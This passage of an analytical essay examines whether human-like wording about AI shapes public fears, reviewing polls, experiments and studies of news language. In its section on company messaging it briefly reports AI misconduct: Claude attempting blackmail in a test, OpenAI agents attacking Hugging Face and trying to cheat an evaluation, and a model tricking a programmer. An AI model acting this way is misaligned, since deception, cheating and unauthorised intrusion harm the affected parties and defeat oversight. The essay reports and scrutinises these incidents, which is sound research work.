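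They explain the poor results for existential risk partly by arguing that people avoid reminders of death and reject messages that contain them. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this explanation directly for AI. The explanation fits badly with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that extinction headlines made participants somewhat more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. People may accept that a danger is real and still feel more urgency about their job or their children.

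### Before and after a public talk

A longer, more personal argument may change minds more than headlines. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote on the danger of superhuman AI. Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end.

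Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 answered both before and after the event. Their median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This makes the change look larger than it was, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of respondents did not change their answer.

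People who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more often. Of the 15 who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. This pattern is plausible, because newcomers had more to learn from the talk, but the groups are very small.

The survey had no control group, so the effect of the arguments cannot be separated from the effect of answering the same question twice in an evening. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the speaker. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and gave high estimates before it began. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and they may have found the talk less convincing than those who answered both. The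 speaker was also one of the study's two authors. Some interested people raised their estimates that evening, but the results are a poor guide to how the wider public would respond.

People in the survey reported more concern after hearing reasons for concern, as did readers of the warning packet and the extinction headlines. Everybody heard the same talk, so this survey, too, did not test the effect of human terms.

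### Whether repeated exposure could add up

People encounter human terms for AI over years, and Hou and colleagues leave open that small effects could accumulate. Whether they do depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose that one article in human terms raises a reader's worry by 0.01 points, which is far too little for any of these experiments to detect, and that a fixed share of the reader's accumulated extra worry survives until the next article. The total then approaches:

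0.01 ÷ (1 − share that survives)

The extra worry levels off at 0.1 points if 90% of it survives from one exposure to the next, and at a full point if 99% does, which would be a very large effect on a five-point scale. No published experiment appears to have measured how long the effects of wording about AI last, so the argument that they accumulate could be right or badly wrong.

The closest evidence on repetition comes from a study of political persuasion, not of how AI is described. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 Americans to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's existing view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and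 some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect of hidden persuasion was growing. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings to raise the subject received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions did not move further.

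This is some evidence against the idea that brief, incidental messages build up into a large effect. But the participants saw few of them. Four in ten never encountered the subject, and the average was three conversations or fewer, whereas someone who follows AI news may see a system described in human terms several times a day. The chatbot also argued for a position that people could notice and resist, and participants who received the hidden messages were somewhat more likely to think that it was trying to persuade them. Most readers would not notice the word "decided" in a news report, so they may not resist it in the same way. An attitude to an economic policy may also be harder or easier to change than a belief about what machines can do.

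Another test on the same platform gives a rough idea of how long such effects last. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that took either a positive or a balanced view of it. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later. If the effect of an article about AI faded at the same steady rate, the combined effect of reading one every week would level off at about six times the effect of a single article. This assumes each article has as much effect as the first, which is unlikely because people get used to familiar phrases.

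Participants' familiarity with AI also limits what experiments such as the one by Hou and colleagues can detect. Nearly nine in ten people in that experiment had already used a chatbot, and most had probably been reading about AI in human terms for years. If those terms had made them more worried, their first set of answers would already have reflected it, and reading eight more pages would have added little.

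Researchers could get around this by taking the human terms away. For example, volunteers could install software that replaces human terms with plain ones in the AI news they browse, but only for half of them. Everyone would answer the same questions about losing control of AI every month for a year. Judging by the precision that Velez and colleagues achieved, the experiment would need about 5,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one they found.

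## What the public thinks could go wrong with AI

Most participants in experiments on AI had opinions about it long before the experiment. Opinion polls can reveal parts of what people think could go wrong, how it would happen and who would be at fault. In American polls from 2026, people often expected AI to harm privacy, jobs, children and the accuracy of information. When asked directly, most also said they were concerned about AI threatening humanity, but more feared what people would do with AI than what AI would do by itself.

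### Harms people name and harms they pick from a list

A list of harms can suggest answers to people, so open questions are a better guide to what they think of unprompted. In February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults what type of technology first came to mind when they thought about AI. Chatbots were the most common answer, and about one person in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Pew had not asked this before (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*), so there is no earlier figure to compare. The question was also about technology rather than danger, so someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still fear a machine that nobody can switch off.

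Two sets of open-ended interviews give a closer view of people's worries. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an AI interviewer asked Claude users in 159 countries about their hopes and fears in December 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Unreliability Top Concern Among Users, Reveals Anthropic Study* reports that their biggest concern was unreliability. In YouGov's interviews with Americans, the accuracy and bias of information was the second most-mentioned topic. People who use a chatbot every week see its mistakes, so it makes sense that Claude users named unreliability first. The Anthropic interviews left out people who avoid chatbots, and their fears may be quite different.

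The largest survey to use a list of possible harms is the first Anthropic Public Record, for which YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that, of 20 harms listed, 64% were worried about job loss, 56% about becoming unable to think for themselves, and 52% about misinformation. Criminal use, which would include fraud, and surveillance were also among the most common worries. These figures include people who were only "somewhat" worried, the second of five levels.

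The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a different question. For Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,320 adults said in June and July 2026 whether AI's impact on each of several areas would be positive or negative over the next ten years:

| Area | Expected a negative impact | Expected a positive impact |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal privacy and data security** | 69% | 6% |
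| **Children's safety online** | 61% | 11% |
| **Employment and jobs** | 58% | 12% |
| **Accuracy of news and information online** | 51% | 12% |
| **Environmental protection** | 48% | 15% |
| **Education and skills** | 40% | 29% |

Privacy ranks above jobs here, as it did in a Fox News poll of voters that Balara (2026) reported in April. In that poll, 63% thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. The order in the Anthropic survey may differ because it asked about personal concerns, or because its list split threats to privacy among several items. National and personal worries can differ widely. In February and March, only 29% of Annenberg's respondents were worried about losing their own job or hours to AI. Leaving out the 30% who were not working raises that figure to about 41%, still well below the share who expected AI to be bad for employment in general.

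### Where loss of control stands

Annenberg's list had no item on loss of control, but other pollsters have asked about it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, published on September 30, 2026, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, about half of them "very" concerned and the rest "somewhat". In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

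Loss of control ranks below several other dangers when surveys compare them. Quinnipiac also asked which concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. (The two options resemble instrument and agent wording, but they describe different dangers, so the result doesn't measure the effect of wording.) In the Anthropic survey, people cited AI "going rogue" less often than criminal use, surveillance or terrorism. Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents and only three worried a majority, so between a quarter and a half were worried about AI going rogue.

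The surveys that put fear of rogue AI at under 50% in late 2025 and 73% in September 2026 don't establish that it rose, because they used different questions, samples and scales. Quinnipiac asked whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, and a person can be somewhat concerned about a remote possibility without counting it among their personal worries.

Support for human control is even harder to interpret. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten of the 2,140 adults in an AP-NORC poll on September 24–28 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Some may have been picturing a system that resists being switched off, and others a bank that lets software reject loan applications. In a survey described in Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial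 Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or medical priority without human supervision. People can object to that without having considered a machine takeover.

The polls are clearer about whom people would hold responsible. In the Anthropic survey, 47% put holding AI companies legally liable for harm among their top three ways of ensuring that AI benefits humanity, more than chose any other measure. Fear of AI does not seem to prevent people from making demands of companies. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Since 73% of the same sample were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, at least 59% must have held both views (73 + 86 − 100). The poll cannot show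 whether these people would have demanded more if they had thought of AI as a mere tool.

### What experts and AI company staff expect

Experts rank the risks differently from the public. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks over the next five years, and showed them one another's reasons between rounds of rating (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts expected the most severe harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and hacking, and from competition between developers or states. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, if organisations and governments took no extra precautions.

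Of the public's three most common worries in the Anthropic survey, only false information was also among the experts' top five risks. But the experts estimated severity, while the public reported worry. Someone can accept that a catastrophe would be worse than unemployment and still worry more about unemployment because it seems more likely to happen to them. The experts themselves thought inequality and unemployment had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with practical precautions.

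What people think could go wrong with AI also depends on how capable they expect it to become. In August 2026, Anthropic compared its own staff's expectations with those of the American public (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). It found that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

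A Korean summary of the research, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample sizes as 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, and says the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. The researchers therefore think the groups differ in their experience of AI's abilities, not in their theories of how AI affects employment.

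Part of the gap between AI company staff and the public probably comes from their jobs. Much of the work at AI companies is programming and computer-based research, which current models do well, while the public includes nurses and truck drivers. Staff may also be too optimistic about a technology they chose to work on. The main findings concern abilities and the economy, so they do not show whether staff fear losing control of AI more than the public does. If people's jobs also shape when they expect superhuman AI, two people could agree about its dangers but worry to very different degrees because only one of them expects it soon.

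### Before and after the incidents of summer 2026

OpenAI first disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on July 21, 2026. If such incidents, or the talk of AI "going rogue" that followed, had greatly changed public opinion, questions that pollsters asked both before and after that date should show it. Several of the surveys that look suitable were finished too early:

| Repeated question | Earlier result | Later result | Was the later survey after July 21? |
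|---|---|---|---|
| **Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life** | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) | No |
| **Annenberg: AI's impact on the US will be negative** | 42% (February–March 2026) | 40% (June–July 2026) | No, it ended on July 19 |
| **Gallup: AI does more harm than good** | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) | Probably not |
| **Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life** | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) | Yes |
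| **Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society** | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Yes, but so was the earlier one |

Answers to the Quinnipiac question, which is the best comparison, hardly changed. Most of the recent increase had come earlier. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that the March figure was 11 points higher than in April 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes another rise over the past year, but Semafor reported it on July 29, so the interviews probably took place before the disclosure. Gallup's 39% is almost the same as the 40% it recorded in 2023.

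The three-point rise from August to September in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) is too small to be sure of. The September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of three points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change between them is about 4.2 points (√(3² + 3²)), which is larger than the rise.

These questions are about AI in general, so fear of losing control of it could have grown while the overall figures stayed the same. Some pollsters did see a change. YouGov titled its article on its September 18–21 poll *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

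Even a clear rise would not show that describing AI failures in human terms caused it. By September, Americans had read about real break-ins, a warning from an Anthropic scientist that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and calls from AI companies' leaders to slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about those calls. President Trump was arguing against a slowdown, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections. YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, so part of any change could come from people following their party. Everyone was exposed to all of this at once, so there is no comparison group that learned of the same events without the human terms.

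The Annenberg survey suggests that opinion can shift on a subject nobody describes in human terms, such as data centres. Among the 1,241 people questioned in both waves, expectations of AI's overall impact did not change significantly, but opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 49% to 61%, the largest of the five changes Annenberg tested.

According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, and has since stayed between 50% and 52%. This plateau is hard to square with a simple theory that repeated exposure to human terms steadily adds to people's worry. Three more years of exposure should have raised the figure, unless something else was lowering it. The same survey did find growing fear about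 work, with 71% expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024.

Opinion can shift within a group even when the overall average is stable. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year. The share who expected AI to reduce jobs rose by 13 points, so fear of job losses is a more obvious explanation for their pessimism than descriptions of AI failures in human terms. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, also link young adults' growing concern to jobs.

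Results from different pollsters cannot fill the gaps in these series. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of the 5,119 adults Pew surveyed in February thought AI was advancing too quickly. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that AP-NORC put it at 64% in September. However, 16% of Pew's respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in the other two polls gave a definite answer. With the unsure included, the three figures appear to rise and then fall. Without them, Pew's figure would be 75%, and the three would appear to decline steadily.

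### Human terms inside a poll question

Pollsters can themselves describe AI in human terms. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024 about possible harms from AI. Before asking any questions, they defined AI as "the ability of computers to learn and act like humans" and included making decisions among their examples. A respondent who had been thinking of spam filters might then picture something more like a person and rate its dangers accordingly. If the definition had instead described AI as software that companies use to find patterns in data, the same respondent might have thought of privacy or of the companies. Everyone read the same definition, so the survey cannot show whether or how much it changed the answers.

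Pew once made a similar change to its wording. In November 2021, it introduced its question by explaining that AI programs are designed to learn "tasks that humans typically do", and 37% of respondents were more concerned than excited. In December 2022, it left out that explanation, and the share was 38%. The human comparison therefore seems unlikely to have had a large effect, though the surveys were 13 months apart and a real change in opinion could have offset it.

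The proper test is a split ballot, in which a pollster randomly assigns each half of a sample a different wording. Detecting a five-point difference four times in five would take about 1,600 people per version, or 3,200 in all. Pew's June 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents, so a large polling organisation could run this test within an ordinary survey.

### The metaphors people choose

Researchers can avoid describing AI to people by asking them to compare it to something else. For *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues collected more than 12,000 metaphors from a nationally representative American sample over 12 months. They grouped the answers into 20 common metaphors and used language models to score how human-like, warm and competent each answer made AI seem. Over the year, human-likeness scores rose by 34% and warmth scores by 41%. The metaphors and scores also helped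 predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it.

The metaphors in these answers became warmer as they became more human-like, so people can picture AI as a person without picturing an enemy. The method shows whether someone thinks of AI as a thief or a friend, whereas a single rating of how human AI seems would treat the two alike.

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, studied how people make sense of AI, using newspaper articles, social media posts and interviews with AI professionals (30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023). They found three main debates: how developers create AI, whether it is a passive tool or something like a "digital mind", and whether to speed up or slow down its development. They also found people use these ways of framing AI to cope with practical difficulties, including deciding who is responsible for its effects on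 society.

It is useful to separate the second and third debates because a person's position in one does not determine their position in the other. For example, an engineer who thinks of AI as a digital colleague may want more of it sooner, while a union official who regards it as only a tool may want to slow it down because employers will use it to cut wages. However, the interviews were with people who work in AI, so they are weak evidence of how common each combination is among the public.

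### Seeing a mind and seeing a threat

In the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey of 3,500 American adults in 2021 and 2023, people attributed more mind to AI in the second year and were more opposed to building very advanced systems. By 2023, one in five believed some AI systems were already sentient, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

Seeing a mind in AI could have made people more afraid of it. But ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and its abilities could have led people both to see a mind in AI and to worry about what would come next. Fear could also have come first, if worried people read more about AI and picked up human ways of describing it.

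A third factor can even reverse a correlation. Anthropic found that people who used AI every day for both work and personal life were less worried than the general public about all 20 harms on its list. Suppose that regular users are also more likely to see a mind in AI, and that in a sample of 200 people the numbers who are worried look like this:

| | See a mind in AI | See no mind in AI |
|---|---|---|
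| **100 regular users** | 30 of 60 worried (50%) | 16 of 40 worried (40%) |
| **100 non-users** | 16 of 20 worried (80%) | 56 of 80 worried (70%) |
| **Everyone** | 46 of 80 worried (58%) | 72 of 120 worried (60%) |

In this invented sample, people who see a mind in AI are ten percentage points more likely to be worried than others with the same experience of AI. But they are slightly less likely to be worried overall, because most of them are regular users, who worry less. A pollster who did not ask about use would conclude that seeing a mind in AI reassures people.

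Random assignment avoids this problem, but neither of the closest experiments isolates how attributing a mind to AI affects fear. The stories about Corion, the invented assistant, also changed what people believed it could do, and the experiment with the companion video measured trust rather than fear. Researchers could show that video to a random half of a new sample and then ask everyone Quinnipiac's question about human survival.

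## Whether industry messaging shapes the public's picture of AI danger

Some critics think people fear the wrong things about AI because AI companies have decided which dangers everyone talks about. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the AI industry itself imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Applied to human terms, the charge combines four claims:

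1. AI companies describe their systems' failures in human terms.
2. The public encounters this wording.
3. The wording changes people's threat models, meaning their ideas of what could go wrong, how, and through whose fault.
4. The change benefits the companies.

The charge depends on all four, and each needs its own evidence. For example, even a large number of headlines about lying chatbots would not show that anyone's fears had changed.

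The charge could be true even if everyone in the industry is sincere. In Ball's view, the industry drew on old stories about intelligent machines and on a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. If only its makers understand AI, reporters have to ask them how dangerous it is, and when they warn that it could kill everyone, they are also boasting about their genius. To Ball, people in the industry now seem to believe the myth themselves.

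Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, objects to utopian promises about AI as much as to panic. Sinha argues that both rely on metaphors that treat software as a mind, and that these metaphors misdirect public concern and derail regulation. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), writing for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, argue in *A New Year’s Resolution for Everyone* that human terms benefit companies by making products seem more capable than they are, drawing attention away from developers when a product does harm, and shifting discussion from present harms to hypothetical ones.

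### How companies describe their own failures

Companies describe AI failures in human terms. Anthropic wrote that Claude "attempted to blackmail the executive" and attributed this to "deliberate strategic reasoning". In its first statement about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused" and said they were trying to "cheat the evaluation". In its longer report, it described an agent that "forgot its initial qualms".

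These phrases describe the model as the one acting, but the accounts around them differ in what they reveal about the company. Anthropic's phrase about strategic reasoning leaves out its own researchers' part in setting up the scenario. In its longer report, OpenAI admits that it failed to monitor the tests, but someone who sees only a quoted phrase about the agent's "qualms" won't learn that.

Anthropic has also published an analysis of several break-ins by its models. The computer scientist Noah Smith points out in UW News' *Q&A* (2026) that, according to this analysis, the alarming behaviour depended heavily on the models' tools and access and on how testers set up the experiment. Smith still complains that "we don't know enough about the cage the beast was in". Outsiders need to know about permissions and safeguards to judge the risk, and replacing "cheat" with a plainer verb would not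 give them that information.

OpenAI also could not have avoided describing the attack as something its agents did just by making itself the subject of every sentence. Nobody at the company told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so "OpenAI used its agents to attack Hugging Face" would have misled readers more than "the agents attacked Hugging Face" did.

Organisations that sell no AI use similar words. The UK AI Security Institute wrote of "deception of this severity" when an Anthropic model tried to trick a programmer. The vocabulary is also older than today's AI companies. Sinha writes that the computer scientist John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" for a 1955 funding proposal, largely to distinguish the project from cybernetics, then the dominant approach. Bender and Inie quote Drew McDermott's 1976 complaint that researchers who named the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND"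 were assuming what they were supposed to prove. Companies inherited many of their human terms from academics, though McCarthy's proposal shows that academics also had reasons to make their work sound impressive.

It is harder to establish how often companies use such terms. Inie, Zukerman and Bender (2026) sorted human terms from scientific texts, news articles and company blog posts into eight categories. The categories, as listed in Glessmer's *Currently reading Inie et al.* (2026), include emotions ("struggling"), human roles ("tutor"), and names and pronouns, as well as the thinking, acting and communicating verbs in Inie's earlier scheme. They show what kinds of wording exist, but not how common each kind is. Clarke (2026), in *Oak National Academy's Aila, Education AI Companies and the Anthropomorphising of AI*, looked at human terms on the websites of companies that sell AI for education,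 but those websites are meant to promote products, not report failures.

A few famous incident reports show that companies sometimes describe failures in human terms. More evidence would be needed to show that companies do so more often than journalists or independent testers, or that they choose human terms when a plain description would have been easy.

### How often researchers and journalists use human terms

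Researchers have counted human terms in scientific papers and in the news. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, automated the job. Their program hides the name of a system in a sentence, so that "the system must decide whether to admit it" becomes "___ must decide whether to admit it". A language model then estimates which pronouns would fit the gap:

score = ln (probability of a human pronoun, such as "she" ÷ probability of a non-human pronoun, such as "it")

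A score of 0 means that a human pronoun like "she" and a non-human pronoun like "it" are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that the human pronoun is about 2.7 times as likely. The average in a random sample of sentences was −3.28, so the non-human pronoun was about 27 times as likely. Most sentences about technical systems therefore don't make them sound very human.

Cheng and colleagues applied the measure to about 602,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers and to 13,719 news headlines about such papers. Scores for the abstracts rose between 2007 and 2023. Headlines scored higher than abstracts but showed no significant rise over time. One weakness of the measure is that a journalist can raise the score by correcting a misconception. The researchers' own high-scoring examples include a warning that large language models "don't actually think".

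*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) adapts the measure to check whether an abstract contains at least one sentence that scores above 0. Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, had people read and classify the texts instead. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used software that labels the role of each phrase in a sentence to find sentences in which AI was the thinker or speaker. They covered 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, from six months before ChatGPT's release to six months after. Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, combined software with coding by hand.

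| Study | Texts | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm*** | Abstracts that mention large language models | At least one sentence where a human pronoun fits better | Over 40% in January 2023, 48% in December 2024 |
| **Shardlow and colleagues** | Abstracts from a 2022 conference | Anything from "learnt" to "knows" | 64% of abstracts, 23% of claims |
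| **Shardlow and colleagues** | 49 news articles from 2023 | The same | 88% of articles, 24% of claims |
| **Ryazanov and colleagues** | 49,120 news sentences that mention AI | "AI" as thinker or speaker | 3.2% of sentences before ChatGPT, 2.3% after |
| **Nguyen and Wischnewski** | 1,631 news articles about language models, 2022–2024 | The model as an agent with a mind | 8.8% of articles |

The rates range from 2% to 88% mainly because the researchers counted different things. Shardlow and colleagues counted "the model learnt the class labels", which an engineer would read as a technical statement. Ryazanov and colleagues counted only sentences about "AI", leaving out those about "the model" or "it". Nguyen and Wischnewski found that 45.5% of the articles presented language models as agents, five times the share that described them as having minds, and that none described them as having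 feelings.

The share of texts found to use human terms depends on the definition, even when the texts come from the same conference. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2022) found such terms in 32 of 81 abstracts (40%), compared with 64% in Shardlow and colleagues' 2025 study of the same conference. (The 2025 paper's summary gives 74%, but its own counts add up to 64%.) Two people who checked samples of sentences for Ryazanov and colleagues agreed on how human the wording was only about 60% to 65% of the time. The checker trained in computer science was more likely to see an ordinary technical term where the social scientist saw a human one. Lay readers and engineers may disagree about a headline in the same way.

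Journalists and researchers in the sample used human terms at almost the same rate per claim. At least one such term appeared in 88% of the news articles and 64% of the abstracts, but the articles contained about 15 claims each and the abstracts about six, so a human term was more likely to appear somewhere in an article. Journalists did use the strongest terms, such as "understands" and "knows", more often. These appeared in 7.3% of their claims and 2.9% of the researchers'.

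The public comes across human terms for AI in the news more often than it used to. The share of sentences about AI that used such terms fell after ChatGPT's release, but the number rose from 190 to 1,011 because the sites published over six times as many articles about AI. Ryazanov and colleagues explain that someone who reads the news in general would therefore see human terms far more often, although someone who reads only AI news would find them a little rarer.

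### Whether the words come from companies

Companies would be responsible for this wording only if journalists took it from them. Bender and Inie say the media have largely let companies set the terms of the debate, "right down to the terminology". Williams and Tobin-Miyaji are more cautious. They suggest that journalists may be repeating developers' language without noticing, but also that journalists have their own motive, since frightening headlines attract readers.

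Some evidence suggests that industry figures are prominent in news coverage of AI. Ryazanov and colleagues cite research on 30 years of British and American coverage in which the ten most-quoted AI experts took up 70% of the space, and experts from industry appeared more than academics. After ChatGPT's release, words for people in charge, such as "CEO" and "president", also became more common in sentences about AI, rising from 0.6% to 1.1% of the labelled expressions.

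But reporters can quote executives without adopting a company's wording. The news report that attributed "went rogue" to OpenAI, for example, used a stronger phrase than the company's first statement did. Ordinary users also sometimes describe AI in very human terms. *AI as We Describe It* (2025) compares how people discuss language models and health on different channels. Most descriptions on every channel treated the models as things, but those on TikTok and Reddit varied the most and included a post about a man who "fell in love with and married his AI bot".

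Some journalists also use human terms against the industry. Nguyen and Wischnewski found articles that called chatbots "bullshitters", a word unlikely to have come from a company press release. Only about 6% of the sentences they examined explicitly denied that a model was an agent, so open criticism of the wording was rare.

A researcher could settle much of this question by comparing each company statement with the news articles about it and recording which human terms journalists copied, dropped or added. None of the counts described above included this comparison.

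### What else could shape people's fears

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) offers a reason to expect wording to affect fear of AI. If writers describe AI without mentioning the people who build and run it, readers may come to see it as an autonomous force that nobody controls. This is plausible, but the news data don't clearly support it. Around the release of ChatGPT, the share of AI articles containing words for danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, while the share of sentences presenting AI as a thinker or speaker fell.

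The dangers reported in the news often came from people misusing AI rather than from AI acting on its own. Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the growth in coverage of AI's dangers to reports of fraud, abuse and other harmful uses. Among the sentences about danger that they checked, the share that referred vaguely to AI's dangers roughly doubled, but the share of articles mentioning human-level or superhuman AI stayed at about 1.9%.

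These figures can't establish what changed people's minds, because several possible causes increased at once. The sites published about 50 AI articles a month that used words for danger before ChatGPT's release and about 377 a month after it. In the same period, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. Pew's measure of concern about AI also rose sharply between December 2022 and August 2023. Descriptions of AI in human terms, reports of danger, and experience of the technology could each have contributed to that rise.

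The experiments avoid this problem, but most lasted a single session, and Hou and colleagues found little immediate effect of human terms on people's views. The study of political persuasion lasted eight weeks, but it concerned a chatbot's arguments about an economic policy. No published experiment appears to have given people company messages about AI failures for weeks or months and compared their threat models with those of people who received the same facts from someone else.

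People also get ideas about AI from sources other than companies. Freire and colleagues point to decades of science fiction about machines with human-like minds. Ball mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Stephen Hawking's warnings, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. None of these people was promoting an AI product. Sinha observes that safety fears have taken over the policy debate about once a year since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause on large AI experiments.

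Ball's own examples weaken the claim that the industry imposed the story, because they show that people outside it were telling the story long before ChatGPT. Ball could reply that the public paid attention only when insiders repeated it. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believed it could soon kill everyone. Ball notes that the claim was old and thinks it had such an impact partly because journalists assumed that people who make AI must know best. If so, companies' reputation for expertise influences the public more than their choice of verbs does. But Coxon was accusing Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, so the warning was not a company message in the ordinary sense.

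The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that people are reacting to the incidents themselves. A company is often the first to announce what its system did, so the public learns of the event and the company's description of it together. Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher, told UW News that the recent attacks alarmed her "somewhat" because companies were running complex, connected systems without standard safeguards and auditing, not because she feared an "anthropomorphized runaway AI". A reader could reach the same view from the facts alone, even if the company had described its agents in very human terms.

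The polls also give some reason to doubt that company messages about rogue machines dominate people's views of AI danger. In September 2026, after weeks of news about the attacks, more Americans still feared that people would use AI to harm humanity than feared that AI agents would do so on their own.

### Selling danger, shifting blame and steering regulation

The claim that companies benefit covers at least three different benefits, and each requires people to believe something different.

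One argument is that danger makes a product look powerful. After OpenAI disclosed its incident, the law professor Ryan Calo wondered in the UW News interview whether the company was trying to match Anthropic by presenting its systems as "just as scary", though he also found the agents' behaviour concerning. Bender and Inie mention research in which people associated the term "artificial intelligence" with more competence than "decision support systems", so names can affect how capable a product seems. Glessmer relays a finding that how human an AI agent appears is a better predictor of whether people adopt it than trust is. But that finding is about the agent's appearance, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a company's description of a failure.

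It is less clear that a frightening failure attracts customers. An investor may see a model's escape from a test environment as proof of technical progress, while a hospital choosing software to manage patient records may see it as a reason to buy from someone else. In the experiments on first impressions, even flattering human-like descriptions hardly made people more likely to choose a product, though none of those experiments studied investors.

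Williams and Tobin-Miyaji also argue that companies use human terms to hide how little their products can do. They cite a report that 95% of businesses' AI pilots had produced no return, but that may have as much to do with the businesses as with the systems. Their argument also became weaker about six months after they published it, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without anyone asking them to. A warning about such systems can be useful even if it helps to sell them.

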